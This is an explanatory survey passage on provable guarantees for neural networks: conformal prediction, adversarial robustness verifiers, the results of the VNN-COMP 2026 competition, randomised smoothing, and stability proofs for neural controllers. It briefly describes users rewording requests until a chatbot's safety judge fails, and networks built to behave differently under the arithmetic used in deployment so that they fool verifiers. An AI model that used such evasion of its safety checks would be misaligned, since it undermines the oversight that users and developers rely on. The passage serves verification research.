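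### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Its guarantee is about coverage, the probability that the set contains the right answer.

Suppose a network gives a probability to each possible label of a picture. An engineer takes 99 labelled pictures that the network did not train on and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means the network did badly. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new picture, the engineer calculates the score each label would have if it were correct, and puts all labels with a score no higher than the threshold into a set.

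If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So there is a 90 per cent chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. Ties can only raise this probability.

The proof uses no facts about the network, so a bad network has the same coverage as a good one. The bad network's sets are larger, though, and a set that contains every label is useless. Coverage is also an average over all inputs. If 90 per cent of a hospital's patients are adults, the sets could include the right diagnosis for every adult and miss it for every child, and coverage would still be 90 per cent.

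### New sources and chosen inputs

These guarantees all fail under distribution shift. If 5 per cent of the inputs start coming from a different source, a true error of 1 per cent can rise to almost 6 per cent, and usually nobody knows that share in advance. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the original model's measured accuracy. They could calculate this guarantee only because they had mathematics problems with known answers. For a safety judge, the source of inputs changes whenever the developer updates the chatbot or its instructions, or when users begin to ask for different things. A controller's commands affect which states it meets next, so a new controller changes the source of its own data.

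A bound on the average error is also of little use for very rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes on its n training examples, a similar argument gives a better bound on its true error, (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. With C = 0 and δ = 0.05, this is the 3/n rule for testing. If the model's description is C = 5,000 bits long, the model must get about 3.5 trillion training examples right, with no mistakes, to guarantee an error rate of at most one in a billion.

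Finally, a bound on average error gives no protection when someone chooses the inputs deliberately, as with the graffiti on the stop sign. If a network has a true error of 1 per cent, an attacker may use only inputs from that 1 per cent, and these may be close to ordinary inputs. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the network classified almost every random point correctly, yet for each training point it misclassified a nearby point on the other sphere. Similarly, a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier misclassify a picture. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can keep rewording the request until the safety judge makes a mistake, and a bound of 16.9 per cent on the judge's average error does not limit how often that will work.

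## Can a trained network be checked for every input in a region?

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered imperceptibly to change the label the classifier assigns. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such pictures in 2013. They found that even the most accurate networks had this weakness, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

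This is partly because a picture contains so many numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has separate brightnesses for red, green and blue. Suppose each brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a classifier's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves every number by 2/255 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 0.24. Each change is only two of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.004, so a test with random noise would reveal little about the effect of such an attack.

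A network is locally robust at a picture if it gives the same label to every picture within a stated distance ε, which usually means that each number in the picture may change by at most ε. With ε = 2/255, each number can take five values, so there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures, far too many to try. An attack program can search among them by gradient ascent, changing the picture to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. If it finds a picture that the network labels differently, the network isn't robust there, but a failed search doesn't prove that the network is robust.

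A verifier is a program that tries to prove whether a trained network has a given property for every input in a region. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time.

### Passing bounds through the layers

A tiny network can compute f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This equals |x|, so for x between −1 and 1 the outputs run from 0 to 1. The simplest verifiers pass intervals through the network. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so these verifiers bound the sum between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but twice as wide as the actual range, because the method bounds each term separately and so allows for both being 1, which can't happen for the same x.

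Linear bounds preserve how each term depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. Neither term is negative, so f(x) is also at least 0. These bounds match the exact range of f, which is 0 to 1.

A method called CROWN does this for whole networks. If the input z of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

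λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, ReLU is itself a straight line over the range and the bound loses nothing. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer with such lines, until it has a limit on the output that is a weighted sum of the network's inputs. The lowest and highest values of a weighted sum are easy to calculate when each input has its own range.

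How tight the bound is depends on the slopes λ. In the example, a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives f(x) ≥ x, which only guarantees that f is at least −1. Equal slopes give the correct bound of 0. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

Small amounts of looseness in each layer's bounds multiply in a deep network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of CROWN's bounds inside digit classifiers with interval bounds to save memory. The output bounds moved by about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. They were still valid, but much too loose to prove anything.

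### Splitting the region

A verifier can also tighten its bounds by splitting the region. If x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is always zero, so even interval arithmetic gives the exact range of f. It also gives the exact range when x lies between −1 and 0.

Linear bounds can prove some properties only after the input region is split. The function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level. Between −1 and 1, the tightest upper limit from linear bounds of this kind is 0.75, so they can't prove that g stays below 0.6. After a split at 0, both units are off in the left half and g is 0. In the right half, ReLU(x) is just x, and ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least x − 0.5, so g is at most 0.5 and the property holds in both halves.

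Branch-and-bound repeats this step. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region, splits it if they are inconclusive, and does the same for each unresolved piece until it has proved the property on all the pieces or found a counterexample in one. The strongest verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor (GPU), according to its developers' tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

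Halving the range of each of five inputs once makes 32 pieces, but halving the range of each of an image's 3,072 brightness values would make more than 10⁹²⁴. For images, the verifier usually splits on a unit inside the network instead. One branch assumes that the unit's input z is at least zero, and the other assumes that it is negative. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that ordinary bound propagation can't make full use of such an assumption, because it bounds each unit separately.

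The solution uses a multiplier β, which gives the method its name. For any β ≥ 0, the output f is at least f − βz wherever z ≥ 0. A lower limit on f − βz over the whole region is therefore also a lower limit on f in the branch where z ≥ 0. The verifier adjusts β and the slopes together to raise this limit as far as it can. This takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that the adjustable slopes take up more memory during splitting than the network's weights do.

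### Why exact checking is hard

If each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check it quickly. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to avoid checking most of them. The method extends the simplex algorithm by letting the values in a proposed solution temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It repairs the violations one at a time, and considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when the repairs don't work.

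Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 units, about ten times as many as earlier tools could handle. Its five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and it advises the pilot or autopilot to turn or carry on. They proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away.

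No verifier can settle every such question in polynomial time unless P equals NP. The proof translates 3SAT, the problem of making a list of clauses true, into a question about a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes

1 − ReLU(z − x − y),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up these values, so with m clauses its output is m only if all of them are true.

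However, an input can be a fraction, and setting every input to ½ would satisfy every clause of any formula. To rule this out, the network has a second output, which adds up ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) over every input x. This expression is the function f from before, shifted by ½, and it equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. With v variables, the total is v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output m and the second v/2. A verifier that could quickly find such an input, or rule one out, could quickly solve 3SAT.

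In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues had argued that the problem is in NP because one can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But they had not shown that, whenever counterexamples exist, at least one has a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange closed this gap by checking a proposed list of which units are on instead, which requires only solving a linear program. They also proved that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

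### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often one or two minutes. A tool scores 10 points for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each set gets 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

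| Tool | Score | Problems settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
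| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner settled 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. AI wrote most of the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, whereas nnenum, an older Stony Brook tool that won in 2020, gave 58.

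The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to check. In 2017, checking some of their properties took days, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 47 of the problems, the property is false, and the tools found an encounter between two aircraft that violates it.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winner proved all 18 of its properties, although some of these let only a single pixel vary. The competition's vision transformers, which use the same kind of layer as language models, have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, but the winner proved only 123 of their 200 properties. The difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how many units can switch on or off within the region and how loose the bounds on the other operations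 are. Several sets leave out pictures that simple methods could already verify, so these success rates don't apply to ordinary pictures.

### How narrow the properties are

In most of the image problems, the task is to prove local robustness at one picture, which means that the label doesn't change within a tiny region around it. The proof doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover pictures outside that region. For example, graffiti on a stop sign changes some pixel values by a large amount, so the picture falls far outside a region where each value can change by at most 2/255.

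One set of problems in the competition concerns a robot's camera that moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre while it looks at an object. Another set has 45 problems about road signs, using networks whose weights are mostly limited to 1 and −1. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36. In a third set, a small network classifies sentences, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network. Of the 1,080 properties in this set, 662 were false.

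The ACAS Xu properties are more useful because their inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can describe every encounter with a distant aircraft by limiting a few numbers, but nobody can describe every picture of a pedestrian that way. Even so, whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move after each piece of advice.

Some researchers want to prove robustness everywhere, not only around chosen images. A classifier with more than one label can't be robust at every point, because its label has to change somewhere, so the property has to allow for inputs near the boundary. A verifier must also compare two runs of the network on different inputs, which makes the problem much larger. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a form of branch-and-bound for such properties and tests it on 817 problems,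 using networks that include ACAS Xu and small image classifiers.

### Training a network to be provable

After ordinary training, many of a network's units can switch on or off even within a small region, so the bounds are loose. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. For each training picture, the program passes intervals covering the region around it through the network and calculates the highest loss they allow. Gradient descent then lowers this upper bound on the true worst loss in the region, which makes the network more robust and easier to verify.

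This has a cost. When a unit adds up its inputs, the width of the resulting interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. Training can keep the intervals narrow only by keeping weights small and units permanently on or off, which leaves the network less freedom to fit the data. Interval bounds also overestimate the worst loss, while an attack program underestimates it because it may miss the worst picture. One of the best current methods, MTL-IBP, therefore mixes the two:

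loss = (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst picture an attack finds) + κ · (limit from intervals),

where κ is between 0 and 1.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly with proof that no allowed change alters the label. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54 per cent and a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. A network with no such guarantee can easily reach an ordinary accuracy of 94 per cent.

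Part of the gap may come from the verifier. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN could not decide 6.58 per cent of the pictures in the first case, so the network may be robust on as many as 72.6 per cent. A version with wider layers was more accurate, at 85.37 per cent, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28 per cent, and 14.33 per cent of the pictures were undecided. The wider network may be the more robust of the two, since it could be robust on as many as 74.61 per cent, but the verifier did not establish this.

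A certified accuracy of 66 per cent is a statistical estimate when applied to new pictures. With 10,000 test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower confidence bound about 1.2 points below the measured figure. A user can also run the verifier on a new picture. If it proves the network robust within ε of that picture, an attacker who changed the original by at most ε cannot have changed the network's label, though that label may already have been wrong.

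### Randomised smoothing

Another method treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks that are too large for a verifier. It adds random noise to a picture many times, has the network classify every noisy copy, and answers with the most common label. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if noisy copies get the top label with probability p, and p is above one half, this smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within a distance of

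σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

To see why, we can think of the noisy copies as a cloud that surrounds the picture and moves with it. In the worst case, the boundary between the top label and all the others is flat and lies directly across the picture's path. This boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the picture's starting point, and p falls to one half only when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary.

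With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, that is a change of about 1.5/255 to each number. VGG-16's pictures have 150,528 numbers, so the change to each is only 0.2/255. More noise increases the distance if p stays the same, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is above 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 0.95. Doubling that distance at the same noise level would take more than 500 trillion copies. Because p is estimated, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. This uncertainty comes from the program's own random noise, so an attacker can't exploit it by choosing the picture.

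### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program, and a bug can make it certify a false property. The competition's count of wrong answers is only a rough measure of such errors, because it also includes invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blames its poor result partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The count can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so if one tool claims that a property holds, they mark it wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

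On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported that all 200 properties hold and got full marks, while no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed every picture for which they found an adversarial example, so a program that always answered "holds" would probably have scored just as well. SobolBox got points for properties it judged true by sampling and optimisation, a method its developer describes as unsound.

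Two other sets make better tests. In one, the organisers turn 100 random logic formulas with known answers into networks, much as in the proof of NP-hardness. The other contains counterexamples hidden where attack programs rarely find them, and the winner's only wrong answer was on this set.

A stronger remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. For each case it rules out, the verifier has found linear inequalities that can't all be true. For example, adding y ≥ 2x + 1, x ≥ y and x ≥ 0 gives 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, contradictory linear inequalities can always be multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added to give an impossible inequality like this one. The proof only has to list the cases and the multipliers, and the checker only has to multiply and add. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed such a checker for the proofs of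 a verifier called Marabou.

The proofs can be enormous. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues made them 37 to 82 per cent smaller by removing facts that the verifier had derived but the proof didn't need. This slowed verification by 7 to 20 per cent. Producing proofs also uses a lot of memory and forces verifiers to switch off some optimisations, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes a more compact proof in two parts. The first part shows that a simplified network has the property, and the second shows that the simplified network's range of outputs includes every output the original can produce. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a proof for every property that a tool claims to have verified.

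One can also verify parts of the verifier itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the component of the verifier VeRAPAK that divides the region into pieces. If this component left a gap between two pieces, the verifier could certify a region it had not fully checked.

A correct proof may still apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the computer works from left to right and rounds down, but 1 if it subtracts first. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Rounding also causes problems when the competition checks counterexamples. In earlier years the rules allowed a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property and another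 could refute it, and both would be correct under the rules.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their outputs in response. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs in deployment. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still analyse the network under exact arithmetic rather than the rounded arithmetic used in deployment. Rounding usually changes the outputs of an untampered network very little, so the danger is greatest when a property only just holds or when the network comes from an untrusted source.

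The alternative is to verify the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of neural-network C code, with known answers, for testing tools that attempt this. Szász and colleagues also suggest running networks in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit that a proof can account for.

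## Can stability be proved when the controller is a neural network?

A verifier can prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a region. That isn't enough to prove stability when the network is a controller, because each output changes the state of the system, and the new state is the network's next input. An output that looks harmless in one step can lead to failure many steps later.

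Take the earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), whose actuator can only deliver inputs between −1 and 1. A network with two hidden units can compute the controller −0.7x, cut off at those limits:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1).

From x = 4.9, the state goes to zero, but from x = 5.1, it keeps growing. The network's output is −1 at both starting points, so a bound on the output is not enough to distinguish them. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system converges to its equilibrium. Here it runs from −5 to 5.

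### How hard the question is

A single ReLU unit in the controller can make stability hard to decide if the system has many state variables. With that unit, a linear system follows one linear rule in half of the state space and a different one in the other half. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997) proved in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems* that basic questions about simple systems of this kind are either NP-hard or undecidable, where undecidable means that no program can answer them correctly in every case. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) note in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard even for a one-unit network.

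*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2021) proved that it is undecidable whether a linear system controlled by a ReLU network of any size is asymptotically stable from every starting state. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that the same question is undecidable for linear systems in which every variable is cut off at −1 and 1. Two ReLU units per variable reproduce the cut-off exactly, as in the example above, so a program that could decide stability for systems with ReLU controllers could also decide it for those systems.

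This difficulty also arises without neural networks. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability in every case of linear model predictive control, a standard method in which the controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out only the first. *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake, 2012) shows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide stability for systems described by polynomials of about degree three.

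The undecidability results apply to an unbounded state space. Over a bounded region, stability is generally decidable if a small numerical error is allowed, according to *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014). In practice, engineers choose a bounded region, so the obstacle is computing time.

### Training a controller together with its proof

Many methods train the controller together with a second network that computes a candidate Lyapunov function V. The loss adds up, over sampled states, the amounts by which V fails to be positive or to decrease. Gradient descent changes both networks, so it can also steer the controller towards behaviour that is easier to prove stable.

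Even if the loss reaches zero, V may rise at states between the samples. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a verifier therefore searches the whole region for a state where V doesn't fall. If it finds one, the program adds this counterexample to the training set and resumes training. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

The earlier two-variable system, x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t), illustrates the loop on a small scale. It has no trainable controller, so with V = x₁² + px₂², training only has to choose p. If the first guess is p = 1, the verifier may find the state (0, 1), where V rises from 1 to 4.25. V falls there only if p is above 5.33, so training moves it to 6. The verifier then finds (1, 1), where V rises from 7 to 7.75. V falls there only if p is above 7, so training moves it to 8. Now V changes in each step by −0.75x₁² + 2x₁x₂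 − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so the search ends.

Verifiers are slow, so most programs first look for counterexamples with the same kind of gradient attack that finds adversarial images, and call the verifier only when the attack finds nothing. The loop of finding counterexamples and retraining may also never end. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, tried it without any preliminary training on a drone and a cart that balances a pole. No controller passed even a test with simulated paths, because counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them.

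The same loop can produce a barrier function h, in which case the verifier searches for a state where h falls too fast. In their later tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues write that switching between properties usually requires changing only a few lines of code.

### What the final proof covers

Suppose the verifier has checked V = x₁² + 8x₂² only where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. From (0, 1), the system moves to (2, 0.5), which is outside this box, so the check doesn't cover what happens next. The proof is valid only for a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the box, because a system that starts in such a set can't leave it while V keeps falling. The largest such set is V ≤ 1, an ellipse that fills 28 per cent of the box, although this system converges from every starting point.

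Near the equilibrium, V falls by less and less, so even slightly loose bounds are not enough to prove that it falls. Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024) excluded a small box around the equilibrium from the check. Li and colleagues instead exclude a small set V ≤ c₁ and prove that V falls whenever it is between c₁ and a larger value c₂. Every path that starts in V ≤ c₂ then enters the small set in a finite time and stays there, though it may never settle at the equilibrium. An example in the α,β-CROWN tutorial adds a tolerance and requires V at the next step to be at most 0.9V + 0.000001. This brings V down to about 0.00001, but not necessarily to zero.

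Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, add a second argument to cover the small ball that the first leaves out. They approximate the closed loop there by a linear system, find a quadratic Lyapunov function for it, and check that the curvature they ignored is too small to matter. But they estimate the curvature from sampled states, so this step is not a proof.

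### How the computing time grows

Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao introduced neural Lyapunov control in 2019, using a general-purpose solver called dReal as the verifier. According to Li and colleagues, the 2019 method doesn't ensure that the controller outputs the command that holds the system at its equilibrium. The intended resting point may then not be an equilibrium, which makes the guarantee of convergence unsound.

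Yang and colleagues instead used α,β-CROWN, which is much faster. In Li and colleagues' comparison on a pendulum with a strong motor, Yang and colleagues' method certified a region with an average area of 71, in units of angle times speed, while the newer method reached about 2,950. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues' method works in discrete time steps and the newer one works in continuous time.

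The larger regions come partly from a theorem by Zubov. It uses the system's distance from the equilibrium, added up over its whole future from a given starting state. In well-behaved cases, this total is finite if the system converges and infinite if it doesn't. Rescaling the total to the range from 0 to 1 gives a function that is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function may cover only part of that region. Li and colleagues train V to resemble this function, using some states from inside the current estimate of the region and others where V is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely pick states inside the region, because the final region for the cart and pole filled less than 1 per cent of the training box.

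Two other kinds of certificate extend the range of systems that can be certified. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) covers systems disturbed by random noise. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) proves that a system's paths converge towards each other.

| System | State variables | What the proof covers | Computing time |
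|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Li and colleagues) | 2 | Reaches a small set around the equilibrium | 4 seconds |
| Cart and pole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Reaches a small set around the equilibrium | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft with noise (Kong and colleagues) | 3 | Reaches its goal safely with probability at least 95 per cent | 23 hours |
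| Artificial random process (Kong and colleagues) | 5 | Reaches its goal safely with probability at least 95 per cent | 32 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Paths approach each other while they stay in a region | 11 minutes |

The times for Li and colleagues are for verification alone, while the others include training. For the six-variable drone, the verifier checked only a thin band around the surface V = 0.2. Like a barrier function, that proves that a drone starting inside the surface stays inside, but not that it settles. Li and colleagues also trained a controller for a drone with twelve state variables. More than a million simulated flights all converged, so the controller may well be stable, but this V doesn't prove it, because longer attacks often still found states where V rises.

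In a noisy system, no function can fall on every path, so Kong and colleagues require V to fall on average. If V starts at 1 or less and is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning one coin into twenty. If V is also at least 20 everywhere in the unsafe region, the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 95 per cent. The program divides the state space into cells and bounds how much V violates these conditions in each, and the proof is complete when the total violation is zero. The proof for the artificial process needed 607 cells with two state variables and 342,208 with five.

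With ten state variables, Kong and colleagues check a million random states instead, which takes about a minute and a half. This shows with near-certainty that the conditions hold on all but at most 0.013 per cent of the state space. In ten dimensions, a cube with that share of the volume still has sides 41 per cent as long as those of the whole space. The bound on the probability of success holds only if the conditions are also true in the unchecked part. When Kong and colleagues trained the controller along with the certificate, they used at most three state variables.

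Harapanahalli and colleagues' result looks like an exception to the growth in computing time. They train one network as the controller and another to define a distance between states, and prove that this distance between any two paths at least halves every seven seconds. If one of the paths is the planned flight, the drone converges to the plan. The proof covers a large region, with positions up to 10 metres from the centre in each direction, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees. However, it doesn't show that the drone stays in this region, and in simulations some flights left it before coming back. The physics is nonlinear in only three of the ten variables, which probably helps limit the computing time, since the program had to divide the region only by roll and pitch.

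### Why bounds loosen over time

Reachability analysis computes the set of states a system can reach, one step at a time. A verifier can compute a box that contains every state reachable in the first step, then use that box as the starting region for the second. But each box is a little too large, so the next step starts from a region that includes states the system can't reach.

One cause of loose bounds is that a variable appears more than once in the calculation. In the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with u = −0.5x, a state between −1 and 1 moves to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier bounds the controller's output separately, it gets −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and then −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. This calculation leaves out that the controller always pushes the state toward zero, which is why the loop is stable.

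Whether a proof succeeds can depend on how a formula is written. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x² between −1 and 1, but it bounds the equivalent x(1 − x) between 0 and 1. Harapanahalli and colleagues rearranged their contraction condition in this way. In a small example, a certain quantity must not be positive, and the rearrangement lowered its upper bound from 1.5 to 0.

Another cause is the shape of the boxes. Suppose each step rotates a system's two-variable state by 45 degrees about the centre and shrinks it by 10 per cent. A square whose sides start 1 away from the centre becomes a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.27 away. Each later step enlarges the box by the same factor, so after ten steps its sides are 11 away from the centre, while every actual state is within 0.5. Tilted shapes or linear bounds would be exact here, but they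 take more computation, and a network's nonlinear units would still add some error at every step.

Reachability analysis suits a manoeuvre that ends, such as a landing. For stability over unlimited time, the bounds would have to stay tight until the reachable set fits inside a set already known to be safe. A Lyapunov function avoids this problem because a proof about one step applies to all later steps.

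Quadratic-constraint methods use that advantage without training a network to be V. They describe each unit by inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, then look for a V that falls for every combination the inequalities allow. In the example at the start, the controller's output lies between −0.25x and −0.7x whenever |x| is at most 4. The next state then lies between 0.5x and 0.95x, so |x| falls at every step. This proof covers every controller between those two lines, even one that jumps between them. The method can therefore fail to prove stability for a network that is in fact stable, as the small-gain theorem can. The looseness comes from the inequalities used to describe the units, and it doesn't build up over time.

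The description can also be exact. For a ReLU unit with input z and output y, only the true value of y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Korda uses such conditions to search for V by semidefinite programming. In tests on random linear systems, this method certified every stable system. It took 46 seconds for systems with 50 state variables and 10 units, and 59 seconds for systems with 10 state variables and 500 units. Korda suggests that worst-case hardness may be the wrong measure for such problems and that smoothed analysis might explain them better, though random systems may be easier than real ones. Detailleur and colleagues applied a refined version to a network with ten hidden units that imitates a model predictive controller, in a system with only two state variables. The certified region was smaller than the region in which the original controller works, but it included some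 states where the original controller does not work.

### From the model to the machine

In all these results the controller reads the state directly. A controller that steers by camera receives a picture, so a proof would need a model of how the picture depends on the state, the light and everything else in view, and nobody has an exact model of that for a street. Engineers can split the problem by proving that the control loop tolerates any error in the estimated position up to, say, 10 centimetres, and then testing how often the vision network's error is larger. The test supports only a statistical claim about pictures like those it used.

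The equations of motion are also uncertain. Hu and colleagues learn them from data, but assume a known list of terms that includes every term in the true equations, so only the coefficients are unknown. For a real machine, an engineer can't be sure that the list is complete. If it is complete and the measurements are exact, a few hundred samples or fewer determine the coefficients exactly. If the measurements contain errors up to a known limit, the proof can cover every system consistent with them. In one simulated example, a magnet holds up an iron ball with a gap of 7 millimetres, and the region they check extends 1.5 millimetres either side.

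All of these systems are simulated, and the models leave things out. The ten-variable drone's controller directly sets how fast the thrust and the angles change, with no limit on its commands. Limits of this kind helped to destabilise the X-15. A proof in continuous time also assumes that the controller reacts instantly, but an onboard computer takes time to measure and calculate. Engineers can cover such differences with a disturbance term, as in robust control, and Korda gives conditions for input-to-state stability that do this for neural controllers. But a verifier that works by splitting must also split the range of the disturbance, which adds dimensions to a calculation that already takes days with six dimensions.

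## Why are large language models so much harder to prove things about?

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each one a probability of coming next. To write an answer, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The output becomes part of the next input, as with a controller, so a proof about the next token covers only the first step of an answer that may take hundreds.

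### The space of prompts

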